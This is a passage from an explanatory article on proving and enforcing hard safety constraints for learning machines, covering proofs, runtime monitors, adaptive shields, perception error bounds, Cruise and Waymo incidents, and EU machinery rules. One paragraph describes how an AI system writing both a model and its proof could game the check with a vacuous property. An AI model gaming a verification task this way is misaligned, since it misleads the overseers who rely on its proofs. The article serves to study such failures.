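| What happens at the edge | The motors push back or the cutter stops | The robot slows down or stops | A warning, then a forced end to the flight |

People can also defeat a boundary without changing it. DGUV reports that some workers are willing to walk into the detection zone if doing so does not slow production much. DGUV advises fitting the zone closely to the dangerous area so that people have less reason to bypass it.

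For drones, an error in the data is the greater worry, because Safeguard would enforce a misplaced no-fly zone just as it would a correct one. Young and colleagues therefore apply the standards for airliners' navigation data to the polygons that define the zones, which includes recording every change back to the original source.

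## How is a constraint shown to be correct?

Gaps like the one in Safeguard's proof, which does not cover how a particular drone falls, are normal. A proof is one link in a chain of evidence that begins with a hazard described in words and ends with a moving machine. For the cart, the chain looks like this:

| Link | On the cart | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in words | The cart must not injure anyone near the wall | Nobody thinks of the load, which can slide off |
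| Formal property | d ≥ 0 at all times, where d is the distance to the wall | The formula covers less than the words |
| Model | Equations for distance and speed, a braking rate of at least B, a control interval of at most T | The track is wet, or the computer responds late |
| Proof | A derivation of d ≥ 0 from the model | A step is invalid, or the software that checks the steps has a fault |
| Program | Code that applies the braking rule | A programmer swaps two variables, or a number overflows |
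| Compiled code | The instructions that the processor runs | The compiler changes what the program does |
| Check during operation | A comparison of measurements with the model | The sensor is wrong, or the alarm comes too late |

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Platzer writes that a program with a safety proof might still fail because the proof contains a mistake or the model is not accurate enough. Computers can check every step of a proof, so the model is usually the greater worry.

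### Program steps and equations of motion

A controller works in steps, but the cart moves continuously between them, and a crash can result from either part. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language that describes both in one formula. According to Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, its programs have six building blocks:

- x := e gives the variable x the value e.
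- ?Q lets the run continue only if the condition Q is true.
- α; β runs α and then β.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β, without fixing which.
- α* repeats α any number of times.
- {x′ = f(x) & Q} lets x change continuously according to an equation, for any length of time while Q is true.

The formula P → [α]Q states that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of α.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the logic to describe a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The cart's problem is the same. If v is its speed, a its acceleration, A the greatest possible acceleration and t a clock, the safety claim is

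Start → [(Control; Motion)*] d ≥ 0

with these parts:

- Start: d ≥ v²/(2B)
- Control: a := −B ∪ (?d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B); a := A)
- Motion: t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}

The control part always permits full braking but permits full acceleration only if the braking rule holds. Because ∪ doesn't specify how to choose between them, the proof covers every method of choosing, including a neural network.

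The cart can go through the loop any number of times, so the proof needs an invariant, a condition that every round preserves. Here the invariant is d ≥ v²/(2B), meaning that the cart still has room to brake. The proof then has three parts:

1. The invariant is true at the start.
2. One round of control and motion preserves it. If the cart accelerates, the test has already ensured that enough room will remain after T seconds. If it brakes, d and v²/(2B) shrink at the same rate, as with the cart's barrier function.
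3. The invariant implies d ≥ 0.

The argument about braking compares rates of change without solving the equations of motion, which helps with machines whose equations have no simple solution. Other rules split a program into its pieces, for example by proving a claim about α ∪ β separately for α and for β. These steps leave mostly ordinary arithmetic. Software can in principle decide whether it is true, but hard cases can take impractically long.

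A failed proof often reveals a missing assumption. Platzer gives the example of proving that a ball dropped from height H never rises above H. The proof must assume a starting speed of zero, because a ball thrown from H could rise higher. Slagel and colleagues found a less obvious condition for a drone that follows another and brakes when it gets too close. To prove that the drone keeps its distance, they had to limit the time between checks to (V_max − V_min)/A, where V_max and V_min are the drones' highest and lowest speeds and A is the braking rate. For drones that fly at 5 to 10 m/s and brake at 2.5 m/s², the limit is 2 seconds.

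### The skull-base surgery robot

In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013), Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues examined a robot for operations at the base of the skull, such as removing a tumour. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted region with virtual fixtures, which are flat boundaries that extend indefinitely. The tool must stay on the safe side of all of them.

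The robot measures the force of the surgeon's hand and converts it into a speed. The tool moves freely when it is more than a distance D from every boundary. The robot slows the tool progressively within that distance, and the tool should stop at the boundary.

At first, the robot slowed all movement near a boundary. This kept the tool inside the region during experiments, but it also slowed movements away from the boundary. The developers therefore wrote a new rule that reduces only the part of the velocity that points towards the boundary:

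new velocity = v − (1 − d/D)(v · n)n

Here v is the velocity before the correction, d is the distance to the boundary, and n is the unit vector pointing from the boundary to the safe side, so v · n is the speed in that direction. Halfway through the slow zone, the rule halves the speed towards the boundary and leaves movement along it unchanged. The software applies the rule to each boundary in turn. The developers knew the calculation was irregular where boundaries meet at an acute angle, but were not sure what effect this had in practice.

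The safety property is that a tool that starts in the permitted region stays there, wherever the surgeon places the boundaries and however the surgeon uses the robot. The tool is on the permitted side of boundary i when (p − r_i) · n_i ≥ 0, where p is the position of the tool's tip, r_i is a point on the boundary, and n_i is the boundary's normal, pointing to the permitted side. Kouskoulas and colleagues could prove the property for a fixed number of boundaries, but adding another would require a new proof. They therefore used an extension of the logic that treats the boundaries as a list of any length.

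Kouskoulas and colleagues first assumed that the software reacts instantly, and proved the rule safe for a single boundary in two dimensions. The real software can react up to 18.2 milliseconds late. If the slow zone were 1 mm wide, a tool moving faster than 55 mm/s could cross it between two checks. They therefore changed the rule so that it predicts the tool's path until the next check and corrects the movement in advance. They proved this version safe for one boundary, but their attempted proof for several boundaries led to a counterexample.

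Correcting the tool's velocity for one boundary can push the tool through another. Suppose a ceiling slopes down to meet a floor at 45°, and the tool is almost in the corner between them. The surgeon pushes it horizontally into the corner at 10 mm/s. The correction for the ceiling removes the part of the velocity that points into the ceiling, leaving 5 mm/s into the corner and 5 mm/s downwards. If the software has already corrected for the floor, the tool goes through the floor. If it corrects for the floor next, it cancels the downward movement, and the remaining 5 mm/s takes the tool through the ceiling.

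The earlier experiments could not have revealed this fault, because they used the old rule. Tests of the new rule would have found it only if somebody had pushed the tool into a sharp corner.

The redesigned rule slows the whole movement again. For each boundary, the software calculates a factor k between 0 and 1 that keeps the tool on the safe side until the next check, and it multiplies the velocity by the smallest of these factors. If the tool is 0.1 mm from a boundary and approaches at 10 mm/s, it would cover 0.182 mm in the 18.2 milliseconds before the next check, so k is 0.55. Slowing the tool further for one boundary cannot push it through another, because the tool travels less far along the same path.

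The surgeon can still pull the tool freely away from a boundary, as the rejected rule was meant to allow. But if the tool is touching a boundary and the surgeon presses even slightly against it, the tool stops completely, whereas the rejected rule would have let it slide along the boundary.

The final proof has 156,024 steps and holds for any number of flat boundaries at any angle in three dimensions. Its main part has 140 cases, one for each combination of ten ways of calculating the force feedback, seven ways the tool can move relative to a boundary, and two outcomes of comparing the results. The researchers wrote a script to guide the proof, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check the proof. The proof covers the algorithm but not the robot's program code. It also assumes that a scale factor is constant, although on the real robot it varies with the force the surgeon applies.

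### Proof, model checking and testing

Model checking lies between testing and proof. A program searches a model's states for one that violates the property, much as the safety game does for shields.

| | Testing | Model checking | Theorem proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people examine | The real machine or a simulation | A model | A model |
| What success establishes | No failure in the cases tried | No failure in the part of the model covered, often for a limited time or a fixed number of objects | No failure for any values that meet the assumptions, for unlimited time |
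| What they get if it fails | An example of a failure | Usually a counterexample | An unfinished proof, which may lead to a counterexample |
| Main human effort | Choosing and running the cases | Building the model | Building the model, finding invariants and guiding the proof |

Model checking has further limits for machines in motion. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) note in *VeriPhy* that it typically relies on a lot of trusted code and handles only restricted problems, such as those with simple equations. However, it needs less human guidance.

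An engineer can prove the braking rule correct for every value of B, but has to test the real brakes to find B for a particular cart, both when the cart is new and when its brakes are worn.

### From the proof to a runtime monitor

The ModelPlex method turns the model and its proof into a runtime monitor. Bohrer and colleagues demonstrate it on a small robot that drives along a corridor and sets its speed directly. In the model, the robot may drive at any speed up to V if the nearest obstacle is at least εV away, where ε is the longest time between checks. Otherwise it must stop. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, the robot must stop if an obstacle is closer than 5.5 cm.

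ModelPlex derives two checks. The controller monitor accepts a new speed v⁺ if

v⁺ = 0, or d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V

It also checks that the controller has reset the clock and has not altered the distance reading. If the check fails, the software stops the robot, and the safety proof covers this response too.

The plant monitor (engineers call the physical part of a system the plant) checks the next measurements. If t⁺ is the time since the last decision and d⁺ is the new distance, it requires

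t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The robot must therefore have enough room left for the rest of the interval. At 25 cm/s, it needs 0.5 cm when 0.20 seconds have passed since the decision. The monitor allows the robot's measured position to differ from the one the equations predict, because real sensor readings would almost never match the prediction exactly.

A failed plant monitor check is more serious than a failed controller monitor check, because the world has already deviated from the model and the proof no longer applies. The software can raise an alarm and try to stop, but nobody can guarantee that stopping will help.

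Platzer's bouncing ball example shows how monitors can expose a bad model. His proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so a real ball would violate the monitors derived from that model, even though the proof is valid. He also notes that renaming the bouncing ball file "car" and proving it again would not make any car safer.

### From the monitor to machine code

ModelPlex produces formulas about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A processor works with numbers of limited size, and an ordinary compiler may contain errors. VeriPhy, the tool that Bohrer and colleagues built, closes both gaps in three steps:

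1. It builds a complete control loop from the monitors and a safe fallback action, and proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that this loop is safe.
2. It replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers. A comparison can then give true, false or unknown. If the software needs at least 55 mm, but knows only that the distance is between 54 and 56 mm, the answer is unknown and the robot stops.
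3. It translates the loop with CakeML, a compiler that comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the program does.

Bohrer and colleagues proved the interval calculations correct in a second theorem prover and the final program correct in a third. They also wrote a separate program that rechecks the proofs from KeYmaera X. Rechecking took 6.5 seconds for the robot.

The trusted part is still large. It includes about 12,000 lines in the cores of two theorem provers, definitions translated by hand from one prover to another, the software that solves the arithmetic, and the drivers for the sensor and motors. The learned controller must also be unable to overwrite the constraint code's memory. The machine code can run out of memory and exit, and the safety theorem does not cover what happens then.

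In the experiments, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. One controller deliberately sped up near the obstacle, and the monitor replaced its command in time. When an obstacle moved towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it. The distance sensor could be off by 3 cm, but the software treated each reading as exact. The experimenters therefore added a safety margin of about 3 cm, and the proof depends on that margin being large enough.

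### Learning inside a proved envelope

According to Platzer, developers can keep training the controller without a new proof as long as every command passes the monitor and the equations of motion are accurate. He reports that using the monitor during training speeds up learning considerably, because it rejects a bad choice immediately, long before the crash that choice would have caused. However, the controller may come to rely on these corrections, as in the pendulum experiment with Neural Simplex.

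When engineers do not know which of several plausible models is right, the software can permit only actions that are safe in all of them, and discard a model when its predictions turn out wrong. If the cart's track may be dry or wet, the software starts with the braking distance for a wet track. Once the cart has braked harder than a wet track would allow, the software can use the shorter distance for a dry one. The controller can also choose actions that help to tell the models apart. The approach works only if one of the models is right, or if the software can adapt one to reality without invalidating its proof.

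### ACAS X: comparing a huge table with a proof

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the one in current aircraft. It tells pilots, for example, to climb or not to climb. The advice comes from large tables that an optimization program calculated. The system resembles a learned controller in that nobody wrote its rules by hand.

According to Platzer, writing the whole table into a program in differential dynamic logic would have produced about half a trillion cases. The verification team instead worked out, for each type of advice, the region of positions and speeds in which following it is safe, and proved this with KeYmaera X. They then compared the advice in the tables with these regions.

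In one case Platzer presents, ACAS X tells the pilot not to climb, and following the advice leads to a collision. Climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or continuing as before would have avoided it. If the developers correct the tables, somebody must repeat the comparison, but the proofs about the regions remain valid.

### Shields that loosen as knowledge grows

A proof for the worst case can make a machine very cautious. Feng and colleagues consider a train on a track with unknown slopes. Suppose its brakes slow it by 2 m/s² on level ground, but a downhill slope can reduce that by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case the train slows by only 1 m/s², so at 20 m/s the shield must allow 200 m to stop. If the track is actually almost level, much of that distance is unnecessary.

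Their method proves the shield safe for any correct bound on the slope's effect, then tightens the bound during operation. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the slope is constant, the upper bound from n measurements is

average of the measurements + z·σ/√n

The number z depends on the permitted probability of error, and is 4.75 for a probability of one in a million. If 25 measurements average 0.20 m/s² and σ is 0.1 m/s², the bound is about 0.30 m/s². The shield can then use a braking rate of 1.70 m/s², and the stopping distance falls to about 117 m. On a track whose slope varies, the shield also adds an allowance for the distance between each measurement and the train's current position.

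Each new bound has a small probability of being wrong, which the software deducts from a safety budget. When the budget is used up, the software stops calculating new bounds from measurements but can keep using the old ones. Feng and colleagues prove that with a budget of ε, the machine stays safe throughout a run of any length with probability at least 1 − ε.

A learned component may decide which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use, but it must do so without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could pick the most favorable ones. The software also never reuses a measurement in a later control step, because the machine's movements may already have depended on it.

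The guarantee assumes that engineers know the distribution of the measurement errors and that the errors are independent. A sensor that always reads too low would invalidate the guarantee, and averaging more measurements would not correct the error. The risk budget covers only one run in one environment. With a budget of one in ten million per run, the limit on the total risk over 10,000 runs is one in a thousand.

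The table shows the results from simulations. The fixed shield never updates its bounds.

| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Score without a shield | Score with a fixed shield | Score with an adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes, precise sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
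| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No controller with a shield crashed, during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance that the fixed shield lost. In the bridge task, the robot with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge, while the robot with the fixed shield never learned to cross. However, the simulations met the shields' assumptions, and several thousand runs are far too few to test a failure probability of one in ten million.

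### Automatic proofs and the choice of property

Finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs. The part of KeYmaera X that checks proofs has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. That code and the arithmetic solvers have to be correct, but a bug in the much larger software that searches for proofs cannot make an invalid proof pass. It therefore doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof.

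Much of the proof work is already automatic. The shields of Feng and colleagues required 32 separate proofs, and KeYmaera X completed 27 of them with trivial help or none. An experienced user could finish each of the other five in under an hour. People still had to write the models, invariants and safety properties, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge takes considerable skill.

The proof checker cannot tell whether the claim is worth proving. An AI system that writes the model and the property as well as the proof could produce a valid proof of a useless statement, by accident or because this is the easiest way to complete its task. On the cart, it could happen in at least three ways:

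- The starting assumptions contradict each other. No cart ever meets them, so the claim "if these assumptions hold, the cart is safe" is true of any controller.
- The control part permits no action in some states. The model then has no runs that continue from there, and so no crashes.
- The motion part includes the condition d ≥ 0. In the model, the cart then cannot pass the wall, whatever its speed.

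Software can catch some of these mistakes. Feng and colleagues require a proof that at least one action is always available, which rules out a control part with no permitted action. The condition d ≥ 0 is harder to judge automatically. The same kind of condition is correct for the bouncing ball, which does stop at the ground and turn around, so a reviewer has to know that a cart that reaches the wall at speed has crashed.

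## What harm can a correct constraint still let through?

Even a valid proof of a worthwhile property rules out only the specified bad event, and only while the proof's conditions hold. People can still get hurt if the model or the sensors are wrong, or if the machine is already in a state where no action can prevent a collision. Even when every condition holds, they can be hurt by a hazard that nobody specified or by one inside the region where the machine is allowed to move. An emergency manoeuvre that prevents one kind of harm can also cause another.

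### Worn brakes

At 2 m/s, the cart's rule permits full acceleration if the wall is at least 1.31 m away, on the assumption that the brakes slow the cart by at least 2 m/s². Suppose the brakes have worn down to 1.5 m/s² and nobody has changed the number in the code:

1. The cart is 1.31 m from the wall, so the rule lets it accelerate for one interval of 0.1 seconds. It covers 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s.
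2. The code runs again and applies the brakes fully. The remaining 1.10 m would be enough with good brakes, but with worn ones the cart needs 2.1²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.47 m.
3. The cart hits the wall at √(2.1² − 2 × 1.5 × 1.10), or about 1.05 m/s.

The proof is still valid, but it covers only carts that brake at 2 m/s² or more, and this cart no longer does. If the code had used 1.5 m/s², the rule would have required 1.68 m and the cart would have stopped in time. Whether an injured person could claim compensation is a separate legal question.

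Small errors in the assumed braking rate matter more than one might expect. In this worst case, the impact speed is 2.1 × √(1 − b/B) m/s, where b is the real braking rate and B is the assumed one. Brakes 5% weaker than assumed lead to an impact at 0.47 m/s, nearly half the impact speed with brakes 25% weaker.

### When a neural network supplies the positions

The proof of the braking rule assumes that d is the true distance to the wall. In many machines, d comes from a neural network that processes camera images. If the network outputs 1.31 m when the wall is really 0.91 m away, the rule permits acceleration, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s even with good brakes. If the network fails to detect a person on the track, the rule has no distance to check and never intervenes. A verified rule's guarantee therefore depends on accurate position data, and someone who tampers with the sensor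 data can defeat a filter in the same way.

An error of known size is easy to handle. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the network's output as

y = g(x) + v

Here g(x) is the true value of the quantity, such as the distance, and v is the error. If v never exceeds some bound b, the constraint code can subtract b from every measured distance, and the proof applies again. Finding b is difficult because nobody has an accurate model of how every possible scene turns into an image.

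Researchers can estimate b from recorded errors instead. An increasingly popular method is conformal prediction:

1. Collect n cases in which somebody has also measured the true value, and calculate the network's error in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable probability α that the bound fails. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up, and use the error at that place in the list as b.

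With 99 cases and α = 5%, b is the 95th smallest error. If the next case comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, its error stays within b with a probability of at least 95%, regardless of the network's internal structure. The 95% is an average over that mix, so if fog is rare in the recordings, the bound may fail for every image taken in fog.

A 95% guarantee per image is weak for a moving machine, because with a camera that takes ten images a second, the error could exceed the bound every two seconds on average. To cover a run of 100 images with 95% probability, the standard approach allows each image only a 0.05% chance of failure. This requires at least 1,999 recorded runs. With exactly 1,999, the bound for each image is the largest error recorded at that point in any run. Such a large bound can make a machine too cautious to be useful.

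Geng and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by letting them depend on the state of the machine. Camera images may blur at high speed, for example, so the bound can be large there and smaller elsewhere. Their method divides the states into regions, searches for the division that gives the best bounds, and calculates all the states the machine could reach. They tested it on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, using a network that worked from images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both tests, the calculated sets were significantly smaller than those from an earlier method whose bounds varied only over time. The result still holds only at the chosen confidence level, and it assumes that the equations of motion are known. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) makes the same assumption for a safety filter with conformal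 error bounds, and also assumes a limit on the sensor noise.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The perception network outputs a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable at every position in the set. For instance, if the aircraft might be in the centre or at the left edge, the shield blocks a left turn. In the case study, unsafe states could be less likely with this shield than with one that assumes perfect perception.

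Their strongest theorem covers a shield that receives perfect positions. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of harm within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Over 100 steps, this limit is 9.5% for λ = 0.1% and 63% for λ = 1%. When the positions come from a network, Scarbro and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee, which covers only the current action and assumes perfect perception afterward. Even this would be straightforward to prove only if the recorded images came from the same mix of situations that the shielded aircraft meets, but the shield changes that mix by changing where the aircraft goes.

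### Hazards that nobody specified

Hess and colleagues consider a complete specification impractical for machines in open environments such as road traffic, because some situations are practically unpredictable and the others are too numerous to list. Their examples include erratic drivers, sudden weather changes and infrastructure faults, which can all occur together.

On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that was possibly too deep to cross, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars had already detected the water, so more accurate sensors would not have solved the problem. The software apparently lacked a strict enough requirement for what to do next. A proof that the car never hits another vehicle would still hold, because driving into deep water does not violate that property.

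### Danger inside the permitted area

A limit on location does not restrict what happens within it. In 2026, Waymo's cars were allowed on freeways and repeatedly drove into stretches closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers the first two groups of incidents:

- In April, there were six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures.
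- On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and began to reopen freeways on June 25.
- In November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break by the highway patrol.

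On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo replied that the entries on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. The entries are therefore evidence of danger rather than actual harm.

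Waymo gives two possible causes for the incidents before the recall: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the fault in the skull-base surgery robot, where correcting for one boundary could push the tool through another. A car can enter a closed lane because it is obeying a rule to keep away from other vehicles. Engineers would have to prove that the car can keep away from other vehicles and stay out of closed lanes at the same time, and decide what it should do when it can't.

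A geofence around the permitted freeways would not have prevented any of these entries. Engineers could exclude each construction site from the permitted area, but only after somebody reports it. That would work better for planned closures, like those in Phoenix, than for a lane a road crew closed ten minutes ago.

### When no safe action is left

The guarantee covers only machines that start inside the safe set, and other people can put a machine outside it. If somebody steps onto the track half a metre in front of the cart while it is moving at 2 m/s, the cart will hit them at 1.4 m/s even under full braking. The constraint code still has to output a command, but every possible command violates the safety property.

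Könighofer and colleagues note that it is formally impossible to compute a shield where no safe action exists, and that in practice engineers lower the safety requirement if they can. Scarbro and colleagues object that a probabilistic shield then permits the least risky action, which may still be entirely unsafe, so such a shield gives no overall guarantee. Their own shield applies the same threshold everywhere and may leave the machine "stuck", with no permitted action. In that case, they suggest aborting the operation or returning control to a person. That is reasonable for a slow aircraft on a taxiway, but a car in traffic may have less than a second to do either.

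A driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian had stopped on a crosswalk when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane struck her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h). She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Braking at that moment would have prevented contact, but the car sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before the impact. By then the car was about 2 m from her and moving at 19.1 mph, and stopping from that speed takes 3.7 m even with hard braking at 1 g.

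The car ran out of safe actions partly because of its own earlier choices. Nearly five seconds before it hit the pedestrian, it had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for that possibility, and the car kept accelerating. Cruise employees later used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through the first collision. Koopman counters that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. A constraint that accounted for possible collisions between other road users would have made the car slow down sooner, but would also make cars slow down in many situations that end harmlessly.

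### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

The car ran over the pedestrian and stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began moving again to pull over out of traffic, and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, for about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the software misclassified the accident as a side collision. The car was designed to stay still after some collisions and pull over after many others. It also failed to detect that a woman was underneath it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout. Investigators hired by Cruise found no hardware or software failure, so the car pulled over as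 designed, but based on a false estimate of the situation.

A proof that covered only the obstacles the car had detected would not have helped, because the car could have pulled over without touching any of them and still dragged the pedestrian. Backup controllers in general have this problem, because their proofs rely on the same state estimate as the switching rule. Koopman adds that the usual name for the goal of such a manoeuvre, a "minimal risk condition", is misleading, because it refers to a stable stop that isn't guaranteed to carry the lowest possible risk.

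Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car in this situation stays where it is. The company estimated that, without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even extensive road testing before launch would probably have missed something that rare. Staying put can also be dangerous, for example if the car has stopped on a railway crossing. Engineers have to decide when each fallback is safe and how the machine can recognize those situations.

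### The cost of caution

Many of these harms would be less likely if the machine stopped whenever the situation was uncertain, but it would also stop for false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises one false alarm in 10,000 checks would stop the machine needlessly about every 17 minutes, or nearly 30 times in an eight-hour shift.

An unnecessary stop on a road can itself be dangerous. Before the 2023 crash, Cruise's cars had already been criticized for blocking traffic and obstructing emergency crews. Koopman suspects this pressure contributed to the decision to make the car clear the lane by itself. He thinks a short wait for a remote operator would have been justified, whatever the public thought about blocked roads.

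Waymo's cars showed a similar fault near school buses. They stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but could drive on before the bus had turned off the lights or retracted its stop arm. The defect description in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. A reasonable rule against blocking other vehicles can weaken a rule that requires the car to wait.

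Cautious limits also give operators a reason to loosen them. Each Waymo freeway restriction made some journeys longer, and the company lifted its own restrictions once it had changed its software or procedures. It had reason to expect an improvement each time, but the entries recurred. Some methods loosen a limit automatically. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that gradually relax their risk threshold as the controller improves. This is risky where accidents are rare, because a controller can perform well for a long time without meeting the situation the threshold was meant for.

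Operators may also switch off software that interferes too often, which is why the developers of the F-16's recovery system put much effort into avoiding nuisance activations. A somewhat looser limit that operators leave on can prevent more harm than a strict one they disable, but nobody can prove this in advance because it depends on how the operators behave.

### Wider margins, monitors and layers

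Engineers can widen the safety margin. If they add 20% to the cart's required distance, the cart may accelerate only when the wall is at least 1.57 m away. With the worn brakes, it then hits the wall at about 0.56 m/s instead of 1.05 m/s. Preventing the collision takes a margin of at least 28%, and engineers can calculate that figure only if they know how badly the brakes can wear. A wider margin helps with errors of limited size, but it doesn't protect a person whom the network fails to detect.

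Engineers can also restrict where and when a machine operates. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo responded to the flooded roads by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while it developed a permanent fix. Such restrictions work even if nobody fully understands the fault, but they reduce service, and someone must identify the hazard first.

A monitor that checks the assumptions can detect that the model is wrong, but perhaps too late. On the cart, speed should drop by 0.20 m/s during the first 0.1 seconds of full braking, but the monitor would measure a drop of only 0.15 m/s. At that point the cart has 0.90 m left and needs 1.27 m to stop. Measuring the brakes at every routine stop would be better, because it would reveal gradual wear well before an emergency. But oil spilled on the track a minute ago would still go unnoticed until the cart brakes on it.

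In the Cruise crash, a monitor limited the harm even though nobody had designed it for a trapped person. The pedestrian's body held the car back, and one front wheel began to spin. The software detected that the car was not moving as commanded and brought it to a gradual stop. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m). The wheel was already spinning 3.8 seconds after the first impact, but the car did not come to rest until 8.8 seconds. The monitor worked because it checked the general assumption that the car moves as commanded, rather than a list of known hazards. Such checks seem to be the best available defence against unforeseen hazards, as long as those hazards affect something the monitor measures. A flooded or closed lane would not affect the car's motion until the car was already in it.

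Layered limits add constraints that work independently. If each of two layers misses one dangerous situation in a thousand and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same one only once in a million. But if both rely on the same camera, the combined figure may stay close to one in a thousand. People can also form a layer. Under new California rules, local officials can geofence an area to keep driverless cars out during an emergency, and companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Human layers are slow, however. Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the collision and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

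Waymo's recall in June combined several of these measures. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its procedures for planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Five months later, three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame.

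## What do safety laws and standards require?

From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the European Union that change their own behaviour by learning must stay within a defined task and space. This rule is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers factory robots and machines like the cart, but not weapons, ordinary road vehicles, or means of transport by air or water. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, meet the safety requirements in Annex III and attach the CE mark to declare that the machine complies.

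### What Annex III requires of control systems

Point 1.2.1 of Annex III contains three requirements for autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic":

1. The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
2. Software that ensures safety must allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions, with a retention period of one year.
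3. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

A hard constraint is an obvious way to meet the first requirement. The cart's movement space is the track in front of the wall, and the braking rule keeps the cart there. Limiting the task is harder, because a robot arm that should only stack boxes could throw one without leaving its zone. Point 1.2.1 also requires that nothing the machine holds may fall or be ejected. That presumably includes the cart's load, so a proof that the cart never touches the wall would not be enough to comply.

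In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) points out that the user, not the manufacturer, often decides what a robot does and where. The task and the space can change from day to day, and a software update or a new arm may require wider limits. Mahler leaves these problems to future standards.

Under the Machinery Regulation, neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A cart with a fixed braking rate in its code complies easily. The adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues is a harder case because it loosens its own limits during operation, with a small probability of error each time. Point 1.2.1 does not specify what probability of error is acceptable.

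Other requirements apply to every control system, whether or not it learns. Hardware faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Protective devices must remain fully effective or stop the machine, so a design that lets the learned controller switch off the constraint code would not comply. Protection must also last for the machine's foreseeable lifetime, so a manufacturer should not base the braking rule on new brakes alone.

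The machine must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. This log and the decision data serve only to prove compliance to the authorities. Mahler notes that the decision data would also help establish who is accountable for an accident, and that other laws might require their disclosure.

### When an outside body must assess the machine

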